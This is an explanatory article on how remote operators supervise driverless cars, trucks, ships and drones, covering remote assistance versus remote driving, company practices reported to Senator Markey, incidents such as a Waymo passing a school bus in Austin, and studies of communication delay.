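# Human supervision and safety management of autonomous unmanned vehicles

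## What operators of unmanned vehicles do

An unmanned vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft, ship or ground robot that travels with no driver, pilot or crew on board, though it may carry passengers. Its onboard automation (hardware and software) does most of the driving, flying or steering. A remote operator watches the vehicle, helps it through situations that the automation cannot resolve, or takes over its controls. How much the operator does varies between industries and, among driverless taxis, between companies.

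Roadworks are a typical reason for a driverless taxi to need help. *Fleet response* (2024), from Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo, gives the example of a car that comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. If the software cannot determine which lane the cones close, the car sends a question to an operator and may stop while it waits. The operator looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. Often the answer only confirms which lane to avoid. In harder cases the operator may propose a particular lane or a whole path. The software keeps checking the car's surroundings throughout and can reject the proposal.

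Remote guidance can go wrong. Hawkins reported in *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic and Then Tried to Run* (2021) that cones across a lane in Chandler, Arizona, left a Waymo minivan stuck at an intersection. When a roadside crew arrived, the minivan began to drive away, then pulled over and blocked a three-lane road. The crew had to complete the trip. Waymo admitted in a statement printed by Vice that its remote team had given the car incorrect guidance.

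Companies set different limits on what remote operators may do. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about those limits. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that operators of Aurora's driverless trucks give information and advice, and that the trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. Waymo also ruled out remote driving in its reply, but described a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. At the time of the reply, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla does allow remote driving as a last resort. According to its reply, an operator can take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph.

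### Who perceives, who decides and who acts

The usual terms for these powers come from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International. Its definitions rest on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment steering, braking, accelerating, watching and manoeuvring needed to drive in traffic. In remote driving, a distant person performs part or all of that task in real time. In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or advice when the automation meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) follows the same wording in its rules for driverless vehicles, the *Order to Adopt*, and adds that a remote assistant may give the vehicle revised goals or alert it to the need to stop. The DMV had first drafted different definitions but changed them after companies objected, according to its *Final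 Statement of Reasons*.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's driving software. That software senses the surroundings, plans a movement, and then acts through the controllers for steering, throttle and brakes. Input at the sensing or planning stage, such as a path the operator draws for the car, is remote assistance because the automation still has to carry out the driving, whereas input that goes straight to the acting stage is remote driving.

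This test does not depend on what equipment the operator uses. Shi and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. If the operator turned a steering wheel or pressed a pedal, and the car used that input only as evidence of whether the obstacle was real, the operator would be providing assistance. Tesla's 10 mph control counts as remote driving under the same test. Waymo's shoulder tool is harder to classify, because the operator commands a movement but cannot set the speed or freely choose the steering angle.

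Continuous monitoring means that an operator watches a vehicle without waiting for a request. Many researchers count it as a third kind of remote operation. Shi and colleagues include it in the other two, arguing that a person can monitor effectively only with a defined purpose, knowing what to look for and how to respond. Waymo's operators do not watch particular cars, while Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, told Markey that its operators monitor the fleet but get involved only on request. German law requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who need not watch continuously but must act when the vehicle requests it.

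The three arrangements then lie on one scale, with more of the work passing to the operator from top to bottom.

| Arrangement | Who perceives | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | The automation, with the operator also watching | The automation, unless the operator steps in | The automation |
| Remote assistance | The automation, with the operator filling gaps | Both: the operator advises and the automation can refuse | The automation |
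| Remote driving | The operator, mainly through the vehicle's cameras | The operator | The operator |

The right-hand column is the easiest to establish, but it can mislead because a person who never touches the controls may still determine what the vehicle does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an operator and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The companies had assured Markey that their automation would ignore dangerous advice. Shi and colleagues describe one way this protection can fail. If an operator declares an area drivable, the software may disregard an object it had already detected there. They consider monitoring mandatory in that situation because the vehicle can no longer reliably avoid collisions by itself.

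### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, without controlling every movement. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, summarises the engineer Thomas Sheridan's five roles for the supervisor. The supervisor plans a course of action, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes to correct it, and learns from the result to plan better. This sequence may repeat many times within one task, and better planning and instruction reduce the need to intervene.

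Sheridan's list describes one person's job, but a driverless-taxi or trucking company divides that job among several departments. Engineers do most of the planning and instructing when they build the software. They also do much of the learning. Aurora, for example, reviews recordings of assistance sessions to improve its product. Waymo's operators do little except intervene, and they join each situation partway through, without having planned or monitored the trip.

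Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by separating four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. At the cones, Waymo's car acquires the information and carries out the movement by itself, but its software cannot work out what the cones mean, so the operator helps with the analysis. In the hardest cases, the operator also helps select the action by proposing a path.

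The same paper grades decision-making on ten levels, which Chen and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, which it carries out at level 5 if the person approves, and at level 6 unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the person afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

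Driverless taxis fit this ladder badly. On its middle rungs, the computer proposes an action and a person has the final say. Operators at May Mobility, a driverless-shuttle company, approve choices that the vehicle has proposed. This resembles level 5, except that the automation then checks the approval and may reject it. At Waymo, the operator suggests a path and the computer can reject it. No rung describes that arrangement, so a single level would not show who has the final say.

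### What an SAE level leaves out

J3016 is better known for its levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, which are based on how much of the dynamic driving task a vehicle's system performs on a sustained basis. At Level 4, the system performs the whole task within set conditions and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. Level 5 is the same but without the restriction on conditions.

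A vehicle's J3016 level does not depend on how often it requests assistance. Remote assistance by definition leaves the driving task with the vehicle, so a taxi that needs an answer every mile and one that needs an answer every thousand miles can both be Level 4. The level also does not determine what the operator can do. Some Level 4 vehicles can hand control to a remote driver for a difficult stretch and take it back afterwards, but others, such as Aurora's trucks, cannot. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, found that J3016's definition of remote assistance did not cover many of the methods they surveyed, and proposed a separate scale for remote human input.

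Public data do not fill the gap, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material", since its cars resolve the vast majority before an operator answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but it does not apply to the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Markey asked for that figure too, and Waymo also withheld it, as a trade secret.

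### Operating limits and the option of stopping

The set conditions in the definition of Level 4 are called the vehicle's operational design domain. They include the places, weather, speeds and times of day in which engineers designed the automation to work. A vehicle can reach the limits of this domain without warning, such as when fog comes down or a police officer redirects traffic, and much of the operator's work is dealing with these situations.

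If neither the automation nor the operator can continue the trip, the vehicle needs to stop somewhere safe. The road industry calls this a minimal risk condition, which the California rules define as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, an Aurora truck that receives no answer from an operator should pull safely off the freeway. German law requires a driverless vehicle to be able to reach such a condition whenever continuing would break a traffic rule. The technical supervisor must then investigate what triggered the manoeuvre before the vehicle leaves that condition.

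Stopping makes the operator's job on the road much easier because it gives them time to study the situation. But a stopped car can still be a hazard. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car aside, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

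A ship can also stop, but this is a less effective safety measure for it. A large ship needs a long distance to stop, and wind and current keep moving it afterwards. It can anchor only where the depth and seabed are suitable, and without power in a busy channel it endangers itself and everyone nearby. The safest option may therefore be to hold position under power or continue slowly, both of which require working machinery.

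An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings produce lift only while it moves. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out. Instead of pulling over in an emergency, an unmanned aircraft therefore has to fly to a safe holding area, return to base or land. Somebody has to choose the destination and check the route beforehand, so more of the supervisor's work falls in Sheridan's planning stage than it does at a taxi company.

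### From military drones to driverless taxis

The American military faced these problems first. Its drone crews controlled aircraft from small trailers, sometimes from the other side of the world. By 2010, Chen and colleagues expected future battlefields to hold hundreds of unmanned vehicles. They wanted single operators to supervise several at once and suggested that armies might borrow methods from call centres.

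Driverless taxi companies have since adopted a system very close to a call centre. A Waymo operator takes a request, deals with it in seconds and returns to a pool to wait for the next, which may come from any car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company's 3,000 vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides and drove four million miles a week. About 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any time. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines. Heavy vehicles are following, and in April 2026 California opened its market to larger driverless vehicles for freight and transit, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced.

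The American company Zipline began delivering blood by drone to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, with staff on the ground overseeing the flights. By contrast, the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* still had a crew aboard when it entered commercial service in 2022, with a plan to move supervision ashore in stages.

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, has studied both military drones and driverless cars, and argues that self-driving vehicle companies are repeating the military's early mistakes. In an interview with Carnegie Council (2021), she likened remote control of a car to an extension cord and said that American drone operations had "underscored in blood" the problems of remote control. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* gives her argument in more detail. Communication delay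 made remote control difficult for the military, and a Waymo operator has told a car to turn left on a light that looked yellow in the video but had already turned red. Confusing controls led drone crews to shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile, and some shuttle companies now use video-game controllers. Operators in both fields alternate between boredom and overload. The military rewrote its training once it understood the skills involved, and set up its drones to fly to a safe area or land if they lost contact.

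The comparison is limited because Cummings was criticizing remote control in 2021, which most of the companies that answered Markey do not allow. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and also a former naval aviator, rejects even a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish while Waymo's operators answer single questions. But in the traffic-light case, the operator gave advice rather than steering the vehicle remotely, and the advice was still out of date when it arrived.

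Cummings told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that every self-driving car today has remote operators "babysitting" it. The word is a poor fit for a pool of operators who watch no particular car, but a fleet can still depend on them. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and gridlocked the city. Cummings says they stopped because they were waiting to hear from their operators.

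## How a vehicle asks for help and receives it

The vehicle's software usually initiates a request for remote assistance. A dispatch system assigns the request to an operator, who studies the scene and answers. The software checks the answer and either acts on it or rejects it, and the company stores a record. Seven companies described these steps in some detail in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026, although each chose what to leave out.

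### What triggers a request

Waymo's letter explains that a car contacts an operator when more context might help, even if the software could confidently proceed. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether someone is still in the car or has left it dirty, while others concern a way around an obstacle. Tesla's passengers can also ask for help, and the operator talks to them over a two-way audio link. A May Mobility vehicle sends a request when it proposes a manoeuvre outside the behaviour that engineers approved in advance. Interiano gives an unusual road closure as an example of when an Aurora truck sends a request.

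Motional, a driverless-taxi company that also answered Markey, described what happens when a car meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops safely, then sends the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or offer another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area instead of waiting for it to clear.

Motional was also the only company to give figures on what its operators help with. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After engineers improved the software's lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share fell to about 6%. These percentages do not show how far the total number of interactions fell. Still, the mix of problems reaching operators can change almost completely within a few years, and an operator who was good at handling the old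 mix may not be good at handling the new one.

Operators do not help with imminent collisions. According to Waymo, the software handles braking and evasive action by itself and keeps driving while a request for help is pending.

### Who answers, and what they see

Software decides which operator takes each request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests but cannot connect to a car at will. Waymo assigns each request to a free operator certified for that type of task, and an operator's account gives access only to the tools that the certification covers. Waymo's Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and deals with emergency services. If one of Waymo's centres fails, the system passes that centre's work to another. Zoox can also move sessions between centres, or reduce the number of taxis in service when its operators are too busy.

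May Mobility's letter is less clear about whether an operator can start a session without a request from the vehicle. The company's operators can assist only by "suggesting or approving driving choices proposed by the vehicle", but the letter also mentions the rate at which the team "initiates sessions".

The operator's view also differs between companies. Zoox gives its operators the car's sensor data, including sound, and shows them the car's planned next action. Motional's operators get data from the exterior cameras and sensors but no picture or sound from the cabin. An operator who can see the car's plan may notice that the software has misinterpreted the scene. Without the plan, the operator can only answer the question on the screen and may not know how the car will act on the answer.

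The operator may respond by answering a factual question, approving a plan that the software has prepared, or drawing a path. Tesla's operators can also send individual commands to lock or unlock the doors, restart a system, change the destination, or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. Tesla's letter lists the nudge separately from remote driving, even though the operator is commanding a movement, as with Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder.

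Waymo says the average time between request and answer is "a matter of seconds". The operator must spend most of that time reading and thinking, since the signal takes only a fraction of a second each way.

### The check, the movement and the record

Before a car acts on an operator's suggestion, its software checks the suggestion against current sensor data. Waymo's letter cites a video in which an operator suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make space, the operator again suggests merging, and the car merges.

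May Mobility's software can adjust or delay a suggestion, and will not carry out an expired command. Motional's car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. With every software release, Waymo's engineers test that the system works as designed, including that it refuses unsafe paths. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional leaves the car in a minimal risk condition and may send staff to it.

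All the companies log these exchanges, but they keep different records. Aurora starts recording when an operator opens the assistance tool, and it links the session to that person's user ID. Its safety department must analyse any crash that happens during a session. May Mobility stores every operator proposal in the vehicle's log and records operators' screens throughout their shifts. It does not keep the raw data streamed from the vehicle once a session ends, so an investigator would have to rely on the screen recording to find out what an operator saw. Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week. Motional trains its software on paths that its operators have reviewed, so that the software needs less help in future.

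Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at an assistance centre and, by Waymo's account, confirmed that its practice followed the industry's guide. They also assessed whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

Little of this record is public. Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its published reply. Interiano repeated that Aurora's operators only give advice. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with the federal regulator, but these do not cover bad advice that leads to a traffic offence but no crash.

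### How five companies divide authority

Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all say in their letters that the automation normally does the driving, but they differ on what an operator may add.

| Company | When operators get involved | What they can contribute | Remote driving | What the automation does with their input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | When a truck requests help | Information and advice | No | Acts on it only if it can find a safe way |
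| May Mobility | When a vehicle proposes a choice | Approval or another suggestion | No | Must validate it; can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Tesla | When a car or passenger requests help | Advice, changes of path, individual commands | Yes, from 2 mph or less and then up to 10 mph | Limits speed and acceleration; checks the connection and the car's condition |
| Waymo | When a car requests help | Answers and suggested paths | No, but can prompt a stopped car to leave a traffic lane at 2 mph (unused outside training as of February 2026) | Can reject it |
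| Zoox | When a car requests help; operators also monitor the fleet | Assessments of the scene and suggested paths | No | Decides whether and how to act on it |

None of the five described an operator who continuously watches one vehicle. Zoox comes closest, but its letter does not explain what operators look for when they monitor the fleet. Operators' powers to suggest a path also vary more than the companies' shared vocabulary implies. Waymo and Zoox explicitly let operators suggest a path, and Tesla lets an operator change the car's path. Interiano mentions only "information or advice" and does not specify whether that can include a path.

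### When the operator drives

Tesla's letter states in one passage that a remote operator may take over driving at 2 mph or less, and in another that direct input begins only when the car is stationary. Tesla says it has this function so that an operator can quickly move a badly placed car, which would otherwise have to wait for emergency services or a Tesla employee.

Remote operators have crashed cars while helping them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases from Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward, then accelerated and turned left over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened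 in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026, an operator was guiding a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter analyst Motorhead (2026) later counted 43 crashes of Tesla's taxis since July 2025, five of them under remote driving. In four of those five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Two of the five reports don't list the operator in the field for who was driving, and mention that a person was in control only in the written narrative.

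These cases do not show how risky Tesla's remote driving is. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but only collisions lead to crash reports. Calculating a rate would also require the number of remote drives that ended without a collision, which Tesla does not publish.

Electrek's three cases all happened within the operator's 10 mph limit. The low speed presumably reduced the damage, but an operator still steered into a fence. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its automation as engaged in all five crashes, so whatever protection it offered while a person was driving did not prevent them. The checks Tesla listed in its letter to Markey cover speed, acceleration, connection quality and the health of the car's systems, with no mention of obstacles. The list may be incomplete, and the two Austin crashes came before the letter.

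Motorhead found no description of a crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is expected, since neither company allows remote driving, and it does not show how often bad advice has contributed to a crash.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions on an undivided road to stop for such a bus.

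The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Three other cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent an operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the operator answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

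The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or explained the operator's mistake. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the operator held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. A foreign licence is an unlikely explanation because the operator worked in Novi, while the Waymo operators who hold only local licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection does not obviously explain the mistake either. The car had stopped for the bus and at least four vehicles had driven past it before the operator replied, so the video would have had to lag by much more than a fraction of a second to show the bus before its signals came on. The operator may have misread the video, but only the NTSB's full investigation is likely to settle that.

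Besides the operator's wrong answer, there was a problem with the software, which Waymo had already recalled in December 2025 because cars could pass a signalling school bus after first slowing or stopping for it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports a federal inquiry into whether the repair worked. The NTSB has added an incident on 25 March to its own investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

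Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district has reported several Waymo cars to the authorities. The footage gave outsiders evidence of the offence independent of Waymo's logs. Few other places where an operator might give a wrong answer have such cameras. In its letter to Markey, sent five weeks after the incident, Waymo withheld all information about events involving remote assistance.

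### Which answers the automation can check

Zoox gave Markey the strongest of the companies' assurances about unsafe advice, saying that its taxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances, but they are more credible for some kinds of advice than for others.

The car can check a suggested path fairly easily, because the path covers a definite stretch of road and the car's sensors can detect whether a cyclist, a wall or another car is in it. The operator understands the scene and the software measures distances and speeds, so the sensors may still detect a cyclist the operator overlooks. Waymo's video shows this protection, which works even if the operator's picture is out of date.

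In Austin, the software asked the operator a factual question about the meaning of the bus's lights and stop arms. Those signals made it illegal to pass. The lane ahead was presumably clear, since other cars were using the road, and a car can pass a stationary bus without coming near any obstacle. Once the software accepted the answer "No", it treated the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle, and a check for obstacles would find nothing wrong. A car with a well-designed collision check can therefore still act on a false answer.

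Waymo says in its letter that the software will respond appropriately if the car's surroundings change during communication with an operator. That helps when correct advice goes out of date. In Austin, however, the operator's answer was wrong from the start, because the bus was signalling before the operator answered and was still signalling when the car drove past.

Approving a plan falls between these cases. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes something outside its approved behaviour, its software can check the route for obstacles, but the operator judges whether an exception is justified. For example, a vehicle might propose crossing a solid line to get around a stopped van. Its sensors can detect that the opposite lane is empty but may not establish whether the van has broken down or is waiting in traffic, which determines whether overtaking makes sense.

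One objection is that the Waymo car's software must already have had some evidence of active signals, because the car had stopped for the bus and asked specifically about them. A better system could weigh the operator's answer against that evidence instead of accepting it outright. Waymo's own description strengthens this objection, because it says the cars sometimes ask for help when they could confidently proceed without it. But the software had good grounds to doubt a "No" only if it was already fairly confident that the signals were active, and the NTSB has not said how confident it was.

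Some invented numbers show what weighing the answer would involve. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active. Suppose also that operators wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time when signals are active, and correctly answer "No" 99% of the time when they are not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

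So even with a very accurate operator, about one "No" in twelve would be wrong in these circumstances. If the software had started at 50%, only one in a hundred would be wrong. An operator's answer deserves much less trust when it contradicts strong evidence from the sensors.

The two possible errors also have very different consequences. A wrong "Yes" keeps a car waiting behind a bus for perhaps a minute longer than necessary, while a wrong "No" can send it past children crossing the road. A company could therefore require a second operator to confirm any "No" about a school bus, or have the car keep checking for stop arms as it pulls away and stop again if it detects one. A second operator looking at the same unclear video might make the same mistake, and both measures would cause some needless delays, but these seem acceptable where the law already requires everyone to wait.

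The companies' claim is therefore strongest for obstacles. It is much weaker for questions the software sends because it cannot answer them itself, and weakest for Tesla's remote driving, where the operator decides where to go instead of the software.

### After a collision

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is also preliminary, mentions no operator involvement until after the impact. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The girl got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between two of the waiting vehicles. The Waymo car braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb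 with minor injuries.

An exchange between the car and an operator takes seconds, so it could hardly have helped in the moments before the impact. An operator in Novi began work after the car had stopped in its lane, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

Waymo told Markey that its cars alert an operator to confirm that a collision has happened, and that the software is designed to pull the car over with or without this confirmation. In Santa Monica, the car stopped in the traffic lane and moved to the kerb after the operator sent directions. Waiting may well have been safer, because a car that has just hit a pedestrian can injure them again by moving, and its sensors may not show whether someone is lying underneath. If the software needs an operator to confirm that the way is clear, it is again relying on a person for a fact it may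 be unable to check.

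## Communication delay and lost links

A remote operator always sees a vehicle's surroundings slightly late, and the operator's commands take more time to reach the vehicle. Engineers call this delay latency. The mobile network causes only part of it, so a faster network does not eliminate it.

### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a remotely driven car. The car's camera captures the scene, and a computer compresses the video so that it can be sent over a mobile network. The network carries the video to the control centre, where another computer decompresses it and a screen displays it. The operator has to notice the pedestrian, decide what to do and press the brake pedal. The command then travels back to the car, whose software turns it into an instruction for the brakes, and the brakes take a moment to respond.

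Engineers usually measure the equipment's share of this delay in two parts. Glass-to-glass latency runs from the camera lens to the operator's screen. Motion-to-motion latency runs from the operator's movement of the steering wheel to the same movement in the car. Neither includes the operator's reaction time.

Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, tested an electric Kia over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. Video took an average of 202 milliseconds (ms) to reach the operator's screen, while a command and the car's acknowledgement took 47 ms round trip. Most of the video delay therefore probably came from the camera, compression and display. The steering sometimes took up to 750 ms to follow a command. The team considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h.

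In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) attached motion sensors to the steering wheels of a car and a remote driving station. The total delay was about 500 ms on commercial 4G and 5G networks. Up to 60% of it was motion-to-motion latency, the time between the remote driver turning the wheel and the car's own wheel turning. The car was parked, so the result excludes the interruptions that can occur when a moving car switches between masts. A faster network would have shortened this car's delay only slightly, though a car with faster steering would have a shorter delay.

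The distance a car covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a delay of 300 ms gives

13.9 × 0.3 ≈ 4.2 metres

before any human reaction time. With a delay of 500 ms and an operator who takes one second to react, the car travels about 21 metres before it starts to brake. A driver in the car with the same reaction time would use up about 14 metres. At Tesla's remote driving limit of 10 mph, the 500 ms delay by itself costs only 2.2 metres, which is a good argument for a low limit.

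A distracted operator can add far more delay than the equipment does. In an experiment described in Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024), a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds.

### Experiments on remote driving

Delay makes steering difficult because a driver constantly corrects the car's path. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, sees no effect at first, and may steer further right. By the time the video shows the car responding, the car has turned too far and the driver has to steer back left.

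Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, had 20 people steer a simulated car through two lane changes marked with cones, under constant delays from 0 to 900 ms. Path errors stayed about the same up to 300 ms, but at 500 ms they were about 60% higher than with no delay, and at 900 ms more than three times as high. Collisions with cones also increased after 300 ms. Lim and colleagues recommend caution from 300 ms, although path errors at 400 ms were not significantly worse than with no delay. People finished the course faster at the longest delays, apparently because they put completing it ahead of driving safely, so completion time is a poor measure of how well someone copes with delay.

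*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) tested how 25 people dealt with roadworks, pedestrians and a faulty level crossing in a simulator. It added 100 or 300 ms to the equipment's existing delay of 413 ms. With the longer delay, drivers changed steering direction more often. Their crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the data are consistent with anything from a 31% decrease to a more than sevenfold increase.

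In a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, a delay of 150 ms did not significantly impair driving. At 300 ms, people drove clearly worse on a difficult course between pylons but often coped with slow or simple tasks. Markey's office cites this study to support its claim that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, which is right for hard tasks but too general.

Remote drivers may not realise that delay is affecting them. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) describes three simulator experiments in which 88 people drove at different delays without being told. Only three mentioned a change in delay. Others blamed tiredness or stiff brakes, or thought they were learning the route. In a fourth experiment, 18 people remotely drove a real car around a test track with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most noticed a change at 495 ms, but one noticed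 no difference at all. A remote driving system should therefore measure the delay and limit the car's speed accordingly, instead of relying on the operator to notice.

Jernberg and Andersson found no agreed limit for delay in earlier reviews. Some studies put the start of harmful effects at 170 ms, while others accepted 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed. The disagreement comes partly from differences between the tasks and partly from how delay is counted. A "300 ms" condition can mean the total delay or 300 ms added to the equipment's existing delay. In Trautmannsheimer's simulator, adding 300 ms brought the total to about 700 ms.

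An experiment without a human driver also produced no clear limit on delay. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had software steer a simulated car at 30 km/h using delayed video. They describe a collapse in performance between 150 and 225 ms of one-way delay. The results on their *LAVT project page* (2026) suggest that the collapse began earlier, since the car completed 93% of runs at 75 ms but only 50% at 150 ms and 37% at 225 ms. With video delayed by 225 ms, adding a 100 ms delay to the commands cut completion to 10%. The figures are little evidence of human limits, because a person can anticipate a bend and this simple software could not. They do show that delay in the commands adds to the harm from delay in the video.

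### Variable delay

A remote driver can learn to steer early if the delay is always the same. When the delay keeps changing, the driver does not know where the car is now or whether the last command has taken effect.

*Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network* (Liu, Kwak and colleagues, 2017) measured delays on a 4G network during a drive around a university campus. The round-trip delay averaged 98 ms and ranged from 56 to 358 ms. Eleven people then drove a one-tenth-scale car around a winding track in the laboratory. With random delays averaging 95 ms, they took twice as long per lap as with no delay and made three times as many lane errors. A constant delay of 358 ms was easier to handle because it was predictable, and laps took 1.5 times as long as with no delay, with twice as many lane errors.

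This suggests holding back each video frame until it is as old as the slowest frame is likely to be, which makes the picture smooth but always late. The experiment did not test how this added delay affects reactions to sudden hazards, because nothing unexpected happened on the track. If a child ran into the road, the operator would see the child up to 300 ms later than necessary. Holding back frames therefore suits slow manoeuvring around fixed obstacles better than driving in traffic.

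In *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six trained operators drove 51 passengers in a simulator, and another car unexpectedly cut in front of them. On the poor connection, the round trip averaged 300 ms, varied by 100 ms either way and lost 2% of the data. Large steering inputs rose from 55% to 76%, and the car crossed lane markings more often, even in the minute before the other car cut in. The experiment increased delay, variation in delay and data loss together, so it cannot show how much harm each one caused.

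### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator an estimate of where the vehicle is now. The software calculates this position from the vehicle's last reported position and speed, the age of that report, and the commands the operator has sent since. It then draws the vehicle over the delayed video, often as a car seen from behind, so the operator can steer the drawn car without waiting for the video to catch up.

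*SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) reviews experiments in which predictive displays improved remote driving, and explains how these displays go wrong. Some calculate the car's movement from a model of the vehicle, which becomes inaccurate on a slippery road or in a crosswind. On ice, the display might show the car turning as commanded while the real one slides straight on, and the operator would not find out until the delayed video arrived. Other displays use the incoming data without a vehicle model, but need time to settle on a good estimate.

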